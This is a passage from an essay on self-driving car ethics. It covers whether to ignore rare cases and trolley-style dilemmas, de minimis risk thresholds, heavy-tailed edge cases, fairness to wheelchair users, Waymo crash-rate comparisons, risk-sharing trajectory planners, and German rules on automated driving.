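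The argument for ignoring unlikely cases depends on how rare they are and how much training for them would affect ordinary driving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that once every 100 billion miles a car has to choose between hitting five people and hitting one, and that an untrained car hits the five half the time. Training that made the car always hit the one would save two lives over that distance on average. Suppose also that the fleet's ordinary driving kills 200 people per 100 billion miles, a fifth of the US average, which the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2023) put at about one death per 100 million miles in testimony to Congress. If the extra training made ordinary driving just 1% more dangerous, it would cause two more deaths, as many as it prevented.

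Basl and Behrends don't measure this side effect, and they endorse neither programmer. The effect could be close to zero, because a large enough network might learn both kinds of driving, and engineers can constrain a car's behaviour in an emergency without changing the training data, as Waymo does with its checking layer. But the reasoning holds whatever the size of the effect. Designers choose a way of driving for all the situations a car will meet, so they cannot work out what to do from a verdict about one situation.

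The argument is a much weaker defence of leaving out other rare cases. The first programmer wants to train the car to avoid crashes, and training it on rare cases, such as a person lying in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, makes it more likely to avoid a crash when they occur.

### The claim that dilemmas do not occur

Engineers often make the simpler argument that crash dilemmas never happen. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, as saying that "we have yet to encounter one of these problems". The robotics entrepreneur Rodney Brooks went further, saying that such questions never come up for human drivers and will not come up for self-driving cars either.

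Chatham's remark is limited evidence. If a fleet encounters no dilemmas in $n$ miles, the rule of three used earlier gives 95% confidence only that they occur at a rate below three per $n$ miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. If none of those miles had contained a dilemma, the rate could still be as high as one in 90 million miles.

Freewheeling replies that people drive so much that even very rare events can happen often. By one estimate, they drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so an event that happened once per 12 billion miles would happen about 1,000 times a year. Waymo's fleet would have had only about a 2% chance of meeting such an event so far. Chatham's experience is therefore compatible with dilemmas happening every day somewhere in the world.

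The reply from scale refutes Brooks but not the first programmer, because more driving proportionally increases both dilemmas and the ordinary crashes that dilemma training might cause. Scale does weaken the argument from limited effort, as the break-even calculation showed.

How rare dilemmas are also depends on what counts as one. Freewheeling recounts a drive on an icy road in the north of England, when a rabbit ran out in front of the writer's father. He could brake and risk a skid that might have killed them both, or run the rabbit over, and he ran it over. This was a choice between two harms, and few experienced drivers would find it far-fetched. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, argues more broadly that ethical decisions arise wherever there is risk, for instance when a driver crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room. In this broad sense, dilemmas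 happen on most trips. Brooks's claim is plausible only for the narrow sense, in which the car must choose whom to kill.

Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, made a more careful case against training for dilemmas in *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (Robohub, 2015). He accepted that dilemmas are relevant but thought people had overhyped them. Careful driving prevents many of them, and quick braking reduces the harm in others. He also asked how a car could know how many people were in the next vehicle, or predict the harm each action would do. He preferred general priorities, such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in the lane, and accepted that they would sometimes fail.

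The uncertainty he described makes dilemma training dangerous as well as difficult. Suppose very good software mistakes an ordinary emergency for a dilemma once in 100 million miles, and real dilemmas arise once in 12 billion miles. The car will then meet 120 false dilemmas for every real one. In each false one, a car trained to choose a victim might steer towards someone when it could have braked without hurting anyone. This is a much better reason for leaving dilemmas out than the claim that they do not exist, and it would still apply if they were ten times as common.

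### Risks small enough to ignore

Some philosophers defend ignoring small risks in general, a view known as the *de minimis* principle. Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake.

One of his reasons is the St Petersburg game. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays \$2 if that happens on the first toss, \$4 on the second, \$8 on the third and so on. The expected payout is

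$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 4 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

which is infinite. Somebody who went purely by expected value would give up everything they owned to play once, although seven players in eight win \$8 or less. Another of his reasons is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. If the promised reward is large enough, even a minute chance that the stranger is honest makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Treating tiny probabilities as zero avoids both results.

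Driving does not raise this problem, because the harm in a crash has a limit. An event with a one-in-a-trillion chance per mile that would kill 50 people adds one expected death per 20 billion miles, or 0.5% of the average US death rate per mile. An ordinary calculation of expected harm already gives such an event little weight, so designers don't need a separate rule for ignoring it. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* similarly argues that worries of Pascal's kind are out of place for probabilities of one in a million or more. For example, it estimates that crossing a road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million each time. Someone who did this once a day for 80 years would have about a 20% chance of such an injury.

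*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) argues that the principle of ignoring sufficiently unlikely risks has no place in rational decisions. It first argues that no single probability threshold suits every situation. A community of 100 people might reasonably ignore a lifetime risk of death of one in 10,000, but a country of 50 million could expect 5,000 deaths from the same risk. The threshold must therefore depend on how many people bear the risk, and this leads to a dilemma about where to apply it.

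Suppose a software flaw gives each car a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing someone. A town with 1,000 of these cars can expect one death in 1,000 years and may decide to ignore the flaw. If 10,000 such towns do the same, about ten people a year will die from a risk that every town called negligible. Applying the threshold to all the towns together avoids this. But Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a regulator would then have to consider the whole population over time, including any other risks likely to be added, which no real person can do. Applying the principle properly would therefore not save the effort it was meant to save.

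For self-driving cars, the town-by-town approach is wrong, since one company installs the same software everywhere. Considering the whole fleet is more practical than one would expect from Lundgren and Stefánsson's general argument, because a company knows roughly how many cars it has and how far they will drive. It knows much less about future software, new cities or the risks that its competitors are ignoring.

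Lundgren and Stefánsson raise another objection to ignoring small risks completely. They imagine a committee choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the committee must treat the paints as equally good, even though the paint without the chemical is never worse and sometimes better. A car company would make the same mistake if it tossed a coin to choose between two versions of its software that differed only in whether they recognised a fallen power line. A defender of the cut-off can avoid this problem by ignoring small risks only when dealing with them requires some sacrifice. But if designers compare a risk with what they would give up to remove it, they are no longer ignoring it.

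Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. Someone who accepts a risk has considered it and judged it worth taking, whereas someone who applies the *de minimis* principle excludes it before weighing anything. The argument from saving lives can justify a company in accepting the risk from some rare cases, but it doesn't justify leaving those cases out of the calculation.

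### How finely to divide the road

A cut-off based on probability alone can exclude even a common event if the event is divided into enough narrow types. The break-even test has the same flaw, since 100 kinds of debris each failed it separately. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in every 100,000 miles, which is common enough for any designer to include. Now divide this scenario by ten colours of van, ten ranges of the pedestrian's age, ten levels of daylight and ten widths of road. If all the combinations are equally likely, there are 10,000 narrower types, each occurring once in a billion miles. A designer with a cut-off of one in 100 million miles could exclude all of them, leaving the car unprepared for people stepping out from behind vans.

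In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) illustrates the same flaw with a game. A computer picks a whole number at random from −1 to some large number, say 1,000, and the player receives that many dollars. There are 1,002 equally likely results, so each has a probability just below one in 1,000. The average prize is \$499.50, and the most a player can lose is a dollar. Yet a player who ignored every result with a probability below one in 1,000 would have no results left to consider. Pruss favours a version of Monton's principle but thinks it must be amended to deal with this problem.

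Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude unlikely states become indifferent to differences among them. They treat a small risk like a much smaller one, and a bad outcome like a far worse one with the same probability. Excluding a state also distorts other decisions, because someone who gives it a probability of zero will refuse any bet on it, however good the odds. Similarly, if a car's software gives zero probability to a person lying in the road, at the start or any later step of the belief update described earlier, the probability stays at zero whatever the cameras record, and the planner can never detect the person.

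Designers can avoid the splitting problem by fixing the categories before looking at the probabilities. They could sensibly group concrete scenarios that call for the same response. The colour of the van makes no difference to what the car should do, so a designer has no reason to divide the type by colour. An outside assessor could approve the categories first, to prevent a company from choosing them to suit the answer. This deals with artificial divisions but not with real ones. Someone pushing a wheelchair backwards with their feet moves differently from someone walking, so a designer might correctly put them in a separate class and then leave out that class because it is rare.

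The philosopher Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, proposes a threshold based on how abnormal an event would be instead of how improbable. In a lottery, any particular ticket is very unlikely to win, but its winning would not be abnormal, since one ticket has to win. On this view, a programmer has no more reason to ignore a blue van on a narrow road at dusk than any other van. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, raised three objections to the theory, which Smith has answered in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. For cars, the proposal works well when scenarios are artificially divided into less probable ones, but it may do worse with unusual people. A designer who seldom sees anyone in a wheelchair could easily class a wheelchair user's ordinary trip to the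 shops as abnormal.

### Adding up the tail

Even types that are separate for good reasons can add up, like the 100,000 oddities that made up 1% of driving in an earlier example. If 10,000 of them each occur once in a billion miles, then together they occur once in 100,000 miles:

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

Waymo's fleet would have encountered about 2,700 such events in its 271.3 million miles. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* predicts that self-driving cars will face this kind of heavy tail.

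As Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), fixing faults as they appear may then never make a car safe. With the same numbers, a fleet would meet about 2,400 of the 10,000 types at least once over 271.3 million miles. Even if engineers fixed each of those perfectly after one encounter, the other 7,600 would still produce an event every 131,000 miles, a reduction in frequency of only 24%. A 90% reduction would take 2.3 billion miles. If the same overall frequency came from ten types, each occurring once in a million miles, the fleet would almost certainly meet all ten within its first 10 million miles.

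Nobody knows which of these pictures is closer to real traffic. Unfamiliar events also need not lead to crashes. A car that has never trained on a runaway shopping trolley may still brake for it as it would for any other obstacle. If cars handle 99% of unfamiliar events safely, the events in the heavy-tail example cause harm once in 10 million miles. Koopman himself thought that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations would help.

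A cap on the total risk from omitted cases deals with the tail more directly than a cut-off for each case. Let $p_i$ be the frequency per mile of an omitted type $i$, and let $h_i$ be the average harm that an unprepared car does when it meets one. The designers then require that

$$\sum_i p_i h_i \leq B$$

where $B$ is the most harm per mile that they are willing to accept from everything they leave out. Dividing a type into smaller ones does not change the sum, so nobody can get round the cap by describing the road more finely. Because the formula includes harm, it also separates cases that a probability cut-off would treat alike. A sheet of cardboard blowing across a motorway and a toddler who has wandered onto one might be equally rare, but omitting the toddler would use up far more of the cap.

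It is hard to show that a company has stayed under the cap. Say the cap is one death per 10 billion miles and omitted events occur once every 100,000 miles. The average omitted event must then have at most a one-in-100,000 chance of killing someone. To show this with 95% confidence from experience alone, the fleet would have to go through about 300,000 such events without a death, which would take about 30 billion miles. The Good–Turing method can estimate how often new types of event turn up, but not how much harm they do. A company would have to rely on simulation and on staging unfamiliar events on a test track.

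### Who is in the tail

A cap on total harm does not limit how much of that harm falls on the same people. If the omitted cases could affect anyone at random, everyone has a selfish reason to accept a cut-off that lowers the total. People who fall under an omitted case every time they leave home do not have this reason.

A software change could halve the yearly risk of being killed by a car, from 10 in a million to 5 in a million, for 999 people out of every 1,000, but raise it to 50 in a million for the remaining person, who uses a wheelchair. Total deaths would fall by almost half. The people who gain still could not claim that the change was in everyone's interest, because the lower average would not help the wheelchair user, whose risk would be five times what it was.

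*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* illustrates this with an extreme thought experiment in which every car in the United States becomes autonomous and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. Hardly anyone would call these cars safe enough, although they save 30,000 lives a year. Part of the horror comes from the lawbreaking, so the example doesn't fully isolate the unfairness. Goodall, citing the philosopher Patrick Lin, gives a milder example. Society might reject a change that reduced total deaths if fewer people died in vehicles but more cyclists were killed.

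Goodall also mentions radiation protection as a possible model. It combines an effort to reduce total exposure with a limit on the dose that any individual may receive. The equivalent for cars would be a cap on total harm and a rule that no group of road users may face more danger from the fleet than from human drivers. Under such a rule, a company could still leave out thousands of odd kinds of debris, because their risks are spread across everybody, but it would have to include wheelchair users, however few appeared in its data.

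### What the crash rates can justify

These worries have to be weighed against a large reduction in crashes. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways and adjusting for which parts of each city its cars use most. It counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. It also raises the human injury figures to allow for an estimated 32% of crashes that are never reported to the police. Up to June 2026, its driverless cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had three crashes involving a serious injury or a death, where average drivers would have had about 58. That is a 95% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99%.

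The table breaks down the injury crashes for the main types. The ranges in the last column are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the counts, treating the human rate as exact.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
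| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

These figures are consistent with an earlier analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. It also found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a wider confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types.

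Researchers outside Waymo have reached a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, then kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Uncertainty from the number of crashes alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 75% for this reduction. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for people. Injury crashes were 81% less common, very close to Waymo's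 own figure. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo published its driverless mileage.

Driverless cars often travel with nobody inside who could be hurt, which complicates safety comparisons with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the severity of crashes that met a common threshold, such as an airbag going off. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars carrying passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%. Empty cars therefore explain only part of the benefit.

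The human average is also an easier standard than the competent and careful driver in the UN regulations. Koopman notes that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and cars too old to have modern safety features. Waymo answers the point about old cars with a study of insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Public mileage data do not allow a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to reach a conclusion about deaths alone. At the US average, 271.3 million miles would involve about 2.7 deaths, too few to distinguish a modest improvement from luck.

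For the average person in these cities, the evidence is strong enough to justify having the cars on the road. It is much weaker for people who are rare in the data. Waymo reports crashes separately for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but not for wheelchair users. Suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair and that human drivers are equally dangerous to all pedestrians. Of the 93 pedestrian injury crashes expected from human drivers over 271.3 million miles, about 0.09 would involve a wheelchair user. If Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are, there would still be a 39% chance of no such crash over that distance. Even if one were added to the seven pedestrian crashes recorded, the overall reduction for pedestrians would stay above 90%. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars are any worse than human drivers for wheelchair users,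 but the low crash rate for pedestrians overall does not rule it out.

Past averages may not apply to future software either. In a message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Koopman warned that every software update or change in where the cars operate could invalidate earlier experience. A developer that retrains its network to improve common manoeuvres could make a rare one worse, and the cars might drive hundreds of millions more miles before anyone could detect this in the crash figures.

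Comparing a fleet with human drivers also cannot show whether any particular omission was justified, because the 82% reduction is the combined result of everything Waymo's designers included or left out. Some omissions may have helped, as Basl and Behrends's first programmer would expect, while others may have led to deaths that a little more work would have prevented. To test an omission, a company could train two versions of its software, one with the rare case and one without, and run both through the same simulated trips. If the version with the rare case drove just as well on ordinary trips, the aim of saving the most lives would give no reason to leave that case out.

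## What moral rules become when cases are left out

A likelihood cut-off decides which cases get a rule, and it also changes the rules that designers do write. An instruction to do the least harm turns into an instruction to do the least harm among the outcomes that the software counts. The effect is easy to see in a formula that Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, proposed for choosing a path when a crash threatens:

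$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

$X$ is the set of outcomes that a path could lead to, $s(x)$ is the severity of outcome $x$, and $P(x \mid X)$ is its probability if the car takes that path. The car takes the path with the lowest total. Goodall thought finding the outcomes and their probabilities was the hardest part technically, and the severity function the hardest part morally, because it puts death, injury and damaged property on one scale.

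His example is a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which he rates as a moderate crash. It can also try to squeeze past, but this works only if the bus swings back into its own lane, which is unlikely. If it doesn't, the car and the bus collide at their corners, which is more dangerous than a full frontal crash.

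The unlikely outcome here is the good one, so a cut-off makes squeezing past look slightly worse than it is. If the corner collision scores 60 and the bus has a 5% chance of swinging back, the path's expected score is 57. Ignoring that chance raises the score to 60. The error can be much larger when the unlikely outcome is a disaster.

### A cut-off inside the sum

Suppose a car can brake hard, which costs 10 for certain because it hurts the passenger's neck. Or it can swerve round a parked van, which costs 1 with a probability of 99% and 1,000 with a probability of 1%, because a cyclist may be behind the van. The expected cost of swerving is

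$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10.99$$

so braking is slightly better. If the software ignores outcomes with a probability below 2%, the cyclist drops out of the sum. Swerving then costs about 1 and looks ten times better than braking.

With the full sum, the car should swerve only if the chance of a cyclist is below about 0.9%. With the cut-off, it swerves whenever the chance is below 2%. At 1.9%, the expected harm from swerving is about 20, twice that from braking, but the software scores it as 1.

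The cut-off also changes who bears the risk. Braking is certain to injure the passenger and swerving is unlikely to injure the cyclist, so the cut-off excludes only the cyclist's injury and the car swerves. A car with this cut-off would put passengers before cyclists in every emergency of this kind, although nobody decided that it should.

Taking the harm into account would help, as with alarm filters. A rule that dropped only outcomes contributing less than 0.1 to the total would keep the cyclist, who contributes 10. But the software would then have to estimate how severe an outcome is before deciding whether to ignore it.

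### Ranked priorities

Ranking harms avoids having to say how many broken legs equal a death. Goodall suggested starting with principles that most people accept: injury is preferable to death, damage to property is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users come first. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen describes a more detailed version with five classes of harm, from death down to the loss of replaceable property. The car first makes sure that it kills nobody. If the probability of a death is negligible, it minimises disabilities, and so on down the list.

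The word "negligible" reintroduces the likelihood cut-off. Without a cut-off, the car would accept any number of certain broken legs to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a death. But a cut-off of one in 10,000 would have it run a one-in-11,000 risk of killing somebody to spare somebody else a sprained wrist.

A ranking covers any unlisted case that the software can sort into its classes, but the software may sort the case wrongly. Suppose a child is crouching inside a large cardboard box in the road, a case the designers never considered. If the software classes the box as property, and the only alternative to hitting it is to brake hard enough to hurt the passenger, the car will follow the ranking exactly and hit the child.

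Goodall gives other examples of rules that go wrong when a computer applies them literally. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm. A car that followed this law to the letter would not brake suddenly, because that can cause whiplash, and might never leave the driveway. A car that minimised the cost of damage in dollars would choose to hit the cheaper of two vehicles, or a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without. Designers could add a rule for each case, but Goodall considers this somewhat futile. In the bridge case, they would still have to decide whether it matters if the bus is empty, carries one passenger or three, or carries children.

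### Braking in the lane by default

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that a car facing a crash should brake by default instead of steering around it. (He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral candidate.) Braking adds little new uncertainty, while a car that swerves may encounter people it has not detected or drivers who react in unexpected ways, and a car that leaves the road may roll over. Hölzer thinks a car should not take those risks until its software can estimate them.

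UN Regulation 157, which governs lane-keeping systems, comes close to this position. Hölzer explains that a system may swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and everyone else. It must not hit anyone in its predicted path or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage. These conditions make braking the default, but they still depend on what the software predicts, so they would not stop the system from swerving into a cyclist it had left out.

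A braking default needs fewer facts about an unlisted case than any of the other rules. The car brakes for the cardboard box without knowing what is inside, provided its filters classify a box as worth stopping for. Braking is also the better choice in the parked van example, and the car can make it without estimating the chance of a cyclist. If that chance were only 0.1%, however, the expected harm would be about 2 for swerving and still 10 for braking.

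Sometimes the default gives no protection. Goodall describes a car waiting at a traffic light while a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind. The car has already stopped, so braking achieves nothing. If the lane beside it were empty, pulling out might save its passengers.

Many people seem to share Hölzer's preference. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, summarises an experiment by Meder and colleagues with 872 participants. A car could brake in its lane, with a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of hitting a pedestrian, or swerve and perhaps hit a bystander. When both risks were 50%, more people chose to stay in the lane than to swerve. When the risk to the bystander was unknown, participants preferred an automated car to stay even if it had an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian, though they did not hold human drivers to the same standard.

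### Sharing risk between paths

A planner can also apply a moral rule all the time, well before anyone has to choose between two crashes. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes one that does. At each step, the software generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each would pose to every road user it has detected. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula fitted to US crash records estimates the harm from the masses, speeds, angle and point of impact, and ignores age and gender.

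The software then gives each path a risk cost:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

$J_B$ is the average risk to everyone involved, and $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between people. $J_M$ depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable. $J_R$ gives less weight to people who are responsible for the danger. The weights $w$ determine how much each principle matters, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave society to choose them.

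Suppose a car is passing a cyclist. On one path, the passenger's risk is 0.002 and the cyclist's is 0.010, so the average is 0.006 and the difference is 0.008. On a second path, both risks are 0.007, so the average is 0.007 and the difference is zero. If the planner minimises the sum of the average and the difference, it takes the second path, because the sum is 0.007 rather than 0.014. The second path has a higher total risk but shares it equally.

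The term for the greatest harm works in almost the opposite way to a cut-off, because it does not depend on how likely each harm is. In the example of the parked van, the greatest harms are 1,000 and 10, so the term favours braking even if the chance of a cyclist is one in a billion. But a possible victim whom the designers left out has no effect on the term, so when the formula contains it, whether a case is included can matter far more than how likely the case is.

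Geisslinger and colleagues set a maximum acceptable risk for their planner, and a car that would exceed it by overtaking a group of cyclists has to stay behind them. If every path exceeds the maximum, the planner ignores comfort and progress and takes the path with the lowest risk cost. It therefore selects a path even in unlisted cases, but it accounts only for the people it has detected and the movements it predicts for them.

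Those expectations contain a hidden cut-off. The planner describes a person's future position by a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around the most likely path. Suppose the standard deviation is half a metre in each direction. The chance that a pedestrian will be 2.5 metres or more from the predicted spot is then

$$e^{-2.5^2/(2 \times 0.5^2)} = e^{-12.5} \approx 0.000004$$

or about four in a million. Real pedestrians almost certainly turn and run more often than that. Nobody set a threshold, but the thin edges of the curve have much the same effect as one.

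Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which accounted for only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner left the car's own risk about the same and clearly lowered the risk to pedestrians and cyclists. In the simulated crashes, however, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under both planners. There were few crashes, and the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They acknowledge that their model covers some extreme cases inadequately.

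Their planner also assesses risk only from the car's point of view. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The car's planner has information about the coming manoeuvre that the other driver lacks, so the two face different amounts of uncertainty. In 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that assessed risk from both points of view increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk for each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with a planner that used only the car's point of view. A third version, which used only the others' points of view, produced the most risk overall. The researchers had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, so the results are more reliable evidence that the point of view matters than of how much it matters.

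Such planners are useful mainly because everyday driving involves sharing risk. The United Nations' benchmark scenarios concentrate on outcomes that are good for everyone, such as avoiding a collision. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) points out that the scenarios do not cover all the ethically difficult situations in ordinary driving. A manufacturer could pass all of them without deciding how much danger a cyclist should bear to save a passenger ten seconds.

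### The duty of care and the person who caused the danger

Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford University, worked with Ford on a rule that uses no table of harms. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he explains that drivers already owe each other a legal duty of care. The car should obey traffic law unless it has to break the law to avoid a collision. For instance, it may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way. If someone breaks the rules and causes an emergency, the car must still do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person without involving anyone else.

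This rule works for many cases that nobody has listed, because the car does not need to predict how badly each person would be hurt. The rule still needs a threshold for risk. Swerving round the parked van has a 1% chance of involving a cyclist, and the rule does not determine whether 1% is enough to forbid the swerve. The rule is also incomplete when nobody is at fault. Gerdes himself mentions falling trees, sinkholes and mechanical failures, where there is no rule-breaker with whom to resolve the conflict. On Goodall's bridge, the bus driver may have broken the rules, but the passengers have not.

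Kauppinen also thinks it matters who caused the danger, but he requires more than a breach of traffic law. In one of his cases, three students race home from a party and jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where one man is walking. Kauppinen argues that she should not steer towards the man, even though staying on course puts three lives at risk instead of one. His reason is that the students knew or should have known that they were creating a danger, could easily have avoided it, and acted voluntarily.

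In a second case, misleading signs send three marathon runners onto an open road that they have good reason to believe is closed to traffic. A driver again has to choose between three people and one. The runners could not have known about the danger, so Kauppinen thinks they keep their full right not to be harmed. The driver should therefore steer towards the one.

Gerdes's rule appears to treat the two cases alike, because in both the car would have to involve a bystander. A car that followed Kauppinen's principle would have to tell recklessness from an honest mistake in about a second. Kauppinen considers this impossible for present and near-future vehicles, but thinks people, though fallible, are fairly good at it. Any simpler test will get some cases wrong. Geisslinger and colleagues' responsibility term, for example, relies partly on whether someone is where the traffic rules allow them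 to be, so it could count the lost runners as responsible. They acknowledge a similar problem with a pedestrian who runs into the street to escape an attacker.

One part of Kauppinen's argument does not depend on knowing what anyone was thinking. Suppose a well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control and must either hit a woman sunbathing in a park or plunge into a ravine with its user. The user has done nothing blameworthy, but he chose to use a machine that might endanger others, while she was only lying on the grass. Kauppinen concludes that the car should by default put more of the risk on its user, perhaps through a random choice that selects the ravine four times out of five. Because this default does not depend on why the car went out of control, it also covers causes that the programmers did not list. It fits less well when the user had no reasonable alternative to using the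 car, for example when taking a heart attack victim to hospital.

### What Germany decided

Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others to consider these questions. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. It wanted manufacturers to prevent dilemmas by designing cars well and making them drive carefully, and it required cars to accept damage to animals or property if this would prevent injury to people.

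The commission refused to give a formula for choosing between one human life and another. It wrote that such decisions depend on the actual situation and cannot "be programmed such that they are ethically unquestionable". Its reasoning relied on a difference between judging in advance and judging afterwards. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court that considers the circumstances may find the driver not culpable. The commission did not think anyone could turn such a judgement into a general instruction.

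The commission still set some limits. A car must not distinguish between victims by age, gender or physical or mental condition, and nobody may offset one victim against another. People who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved. The commission added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It is hard to see how a car could act on that in a dilemma without some offsetting. One possible reading is that designers may choose a general way of driving that injures fewer people, even though the car must not compare numbers of victims in a particular crash.

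Public support for saving the greater number is less clear than some writers suggest. In a recent book, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair cite a survey as showing that 81.6% of people still wanted to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment instead. Hölzer checked the survey's supplementary data, which appear to show 81.6% for equal treatment and 17.9% for saving more lives.

Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving requires, by Hölzer's account, a system that avoids and reduces harm, puts human life first when different interests conflict, and gives no further weight to personal characteristics when harm to human life is unavoidable. These requirements don't settle whether five lives outweigh one. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of dilemmas.

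Germany regulates the approval and operation of such vehicles through the transport ministry's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), last amended in May 2026. The ordinance requires a vehicle to detect people, animals and objects around it, weigh the risks to everything the law protects, predict how the things it has detected will move, and choose a suitable manoeuvre. It gives no method for weighing the risks, so in practice manufacturers have to supply one.

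It does include two simplifications. The first assumes that moving vehicles slow down at no more than 10 metres per second squared. In the earlier example of two cars at 90 km/h, using this limit instead of 8 would widen the safe gap from 41 to 49 metres, which is still too little if the car in front stops dead. The second is a cut-off expressed in words. An authority deciding whether an area is suitable for driverless vehicles disregards "unforeseeable circumstances".

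### Why rules misfire at their edges

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why any general rule will give the wrong result in some cases. A rule picks out cases by a feature that is easy to recognise and usually goes with whatever the rule-maker cares about. In one of his examples, a restaurant bans dogs because they annoy diners. The ban covers too much, since it keeps out well-behaved dogs, and too little, since it does nothing about other nuisances.

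Braking by default is meant to reduce harm, but it covers both too much and too little. It covers too much if a lorry is close behind and the next lane is clearly empty, because braking then does more harm than moving over. It covers too little if the car has already stopped and the danger is coming from behind. Designers can add exceptions, but each exception is another rule that can cover too much or too little, as with Floridi's cat.

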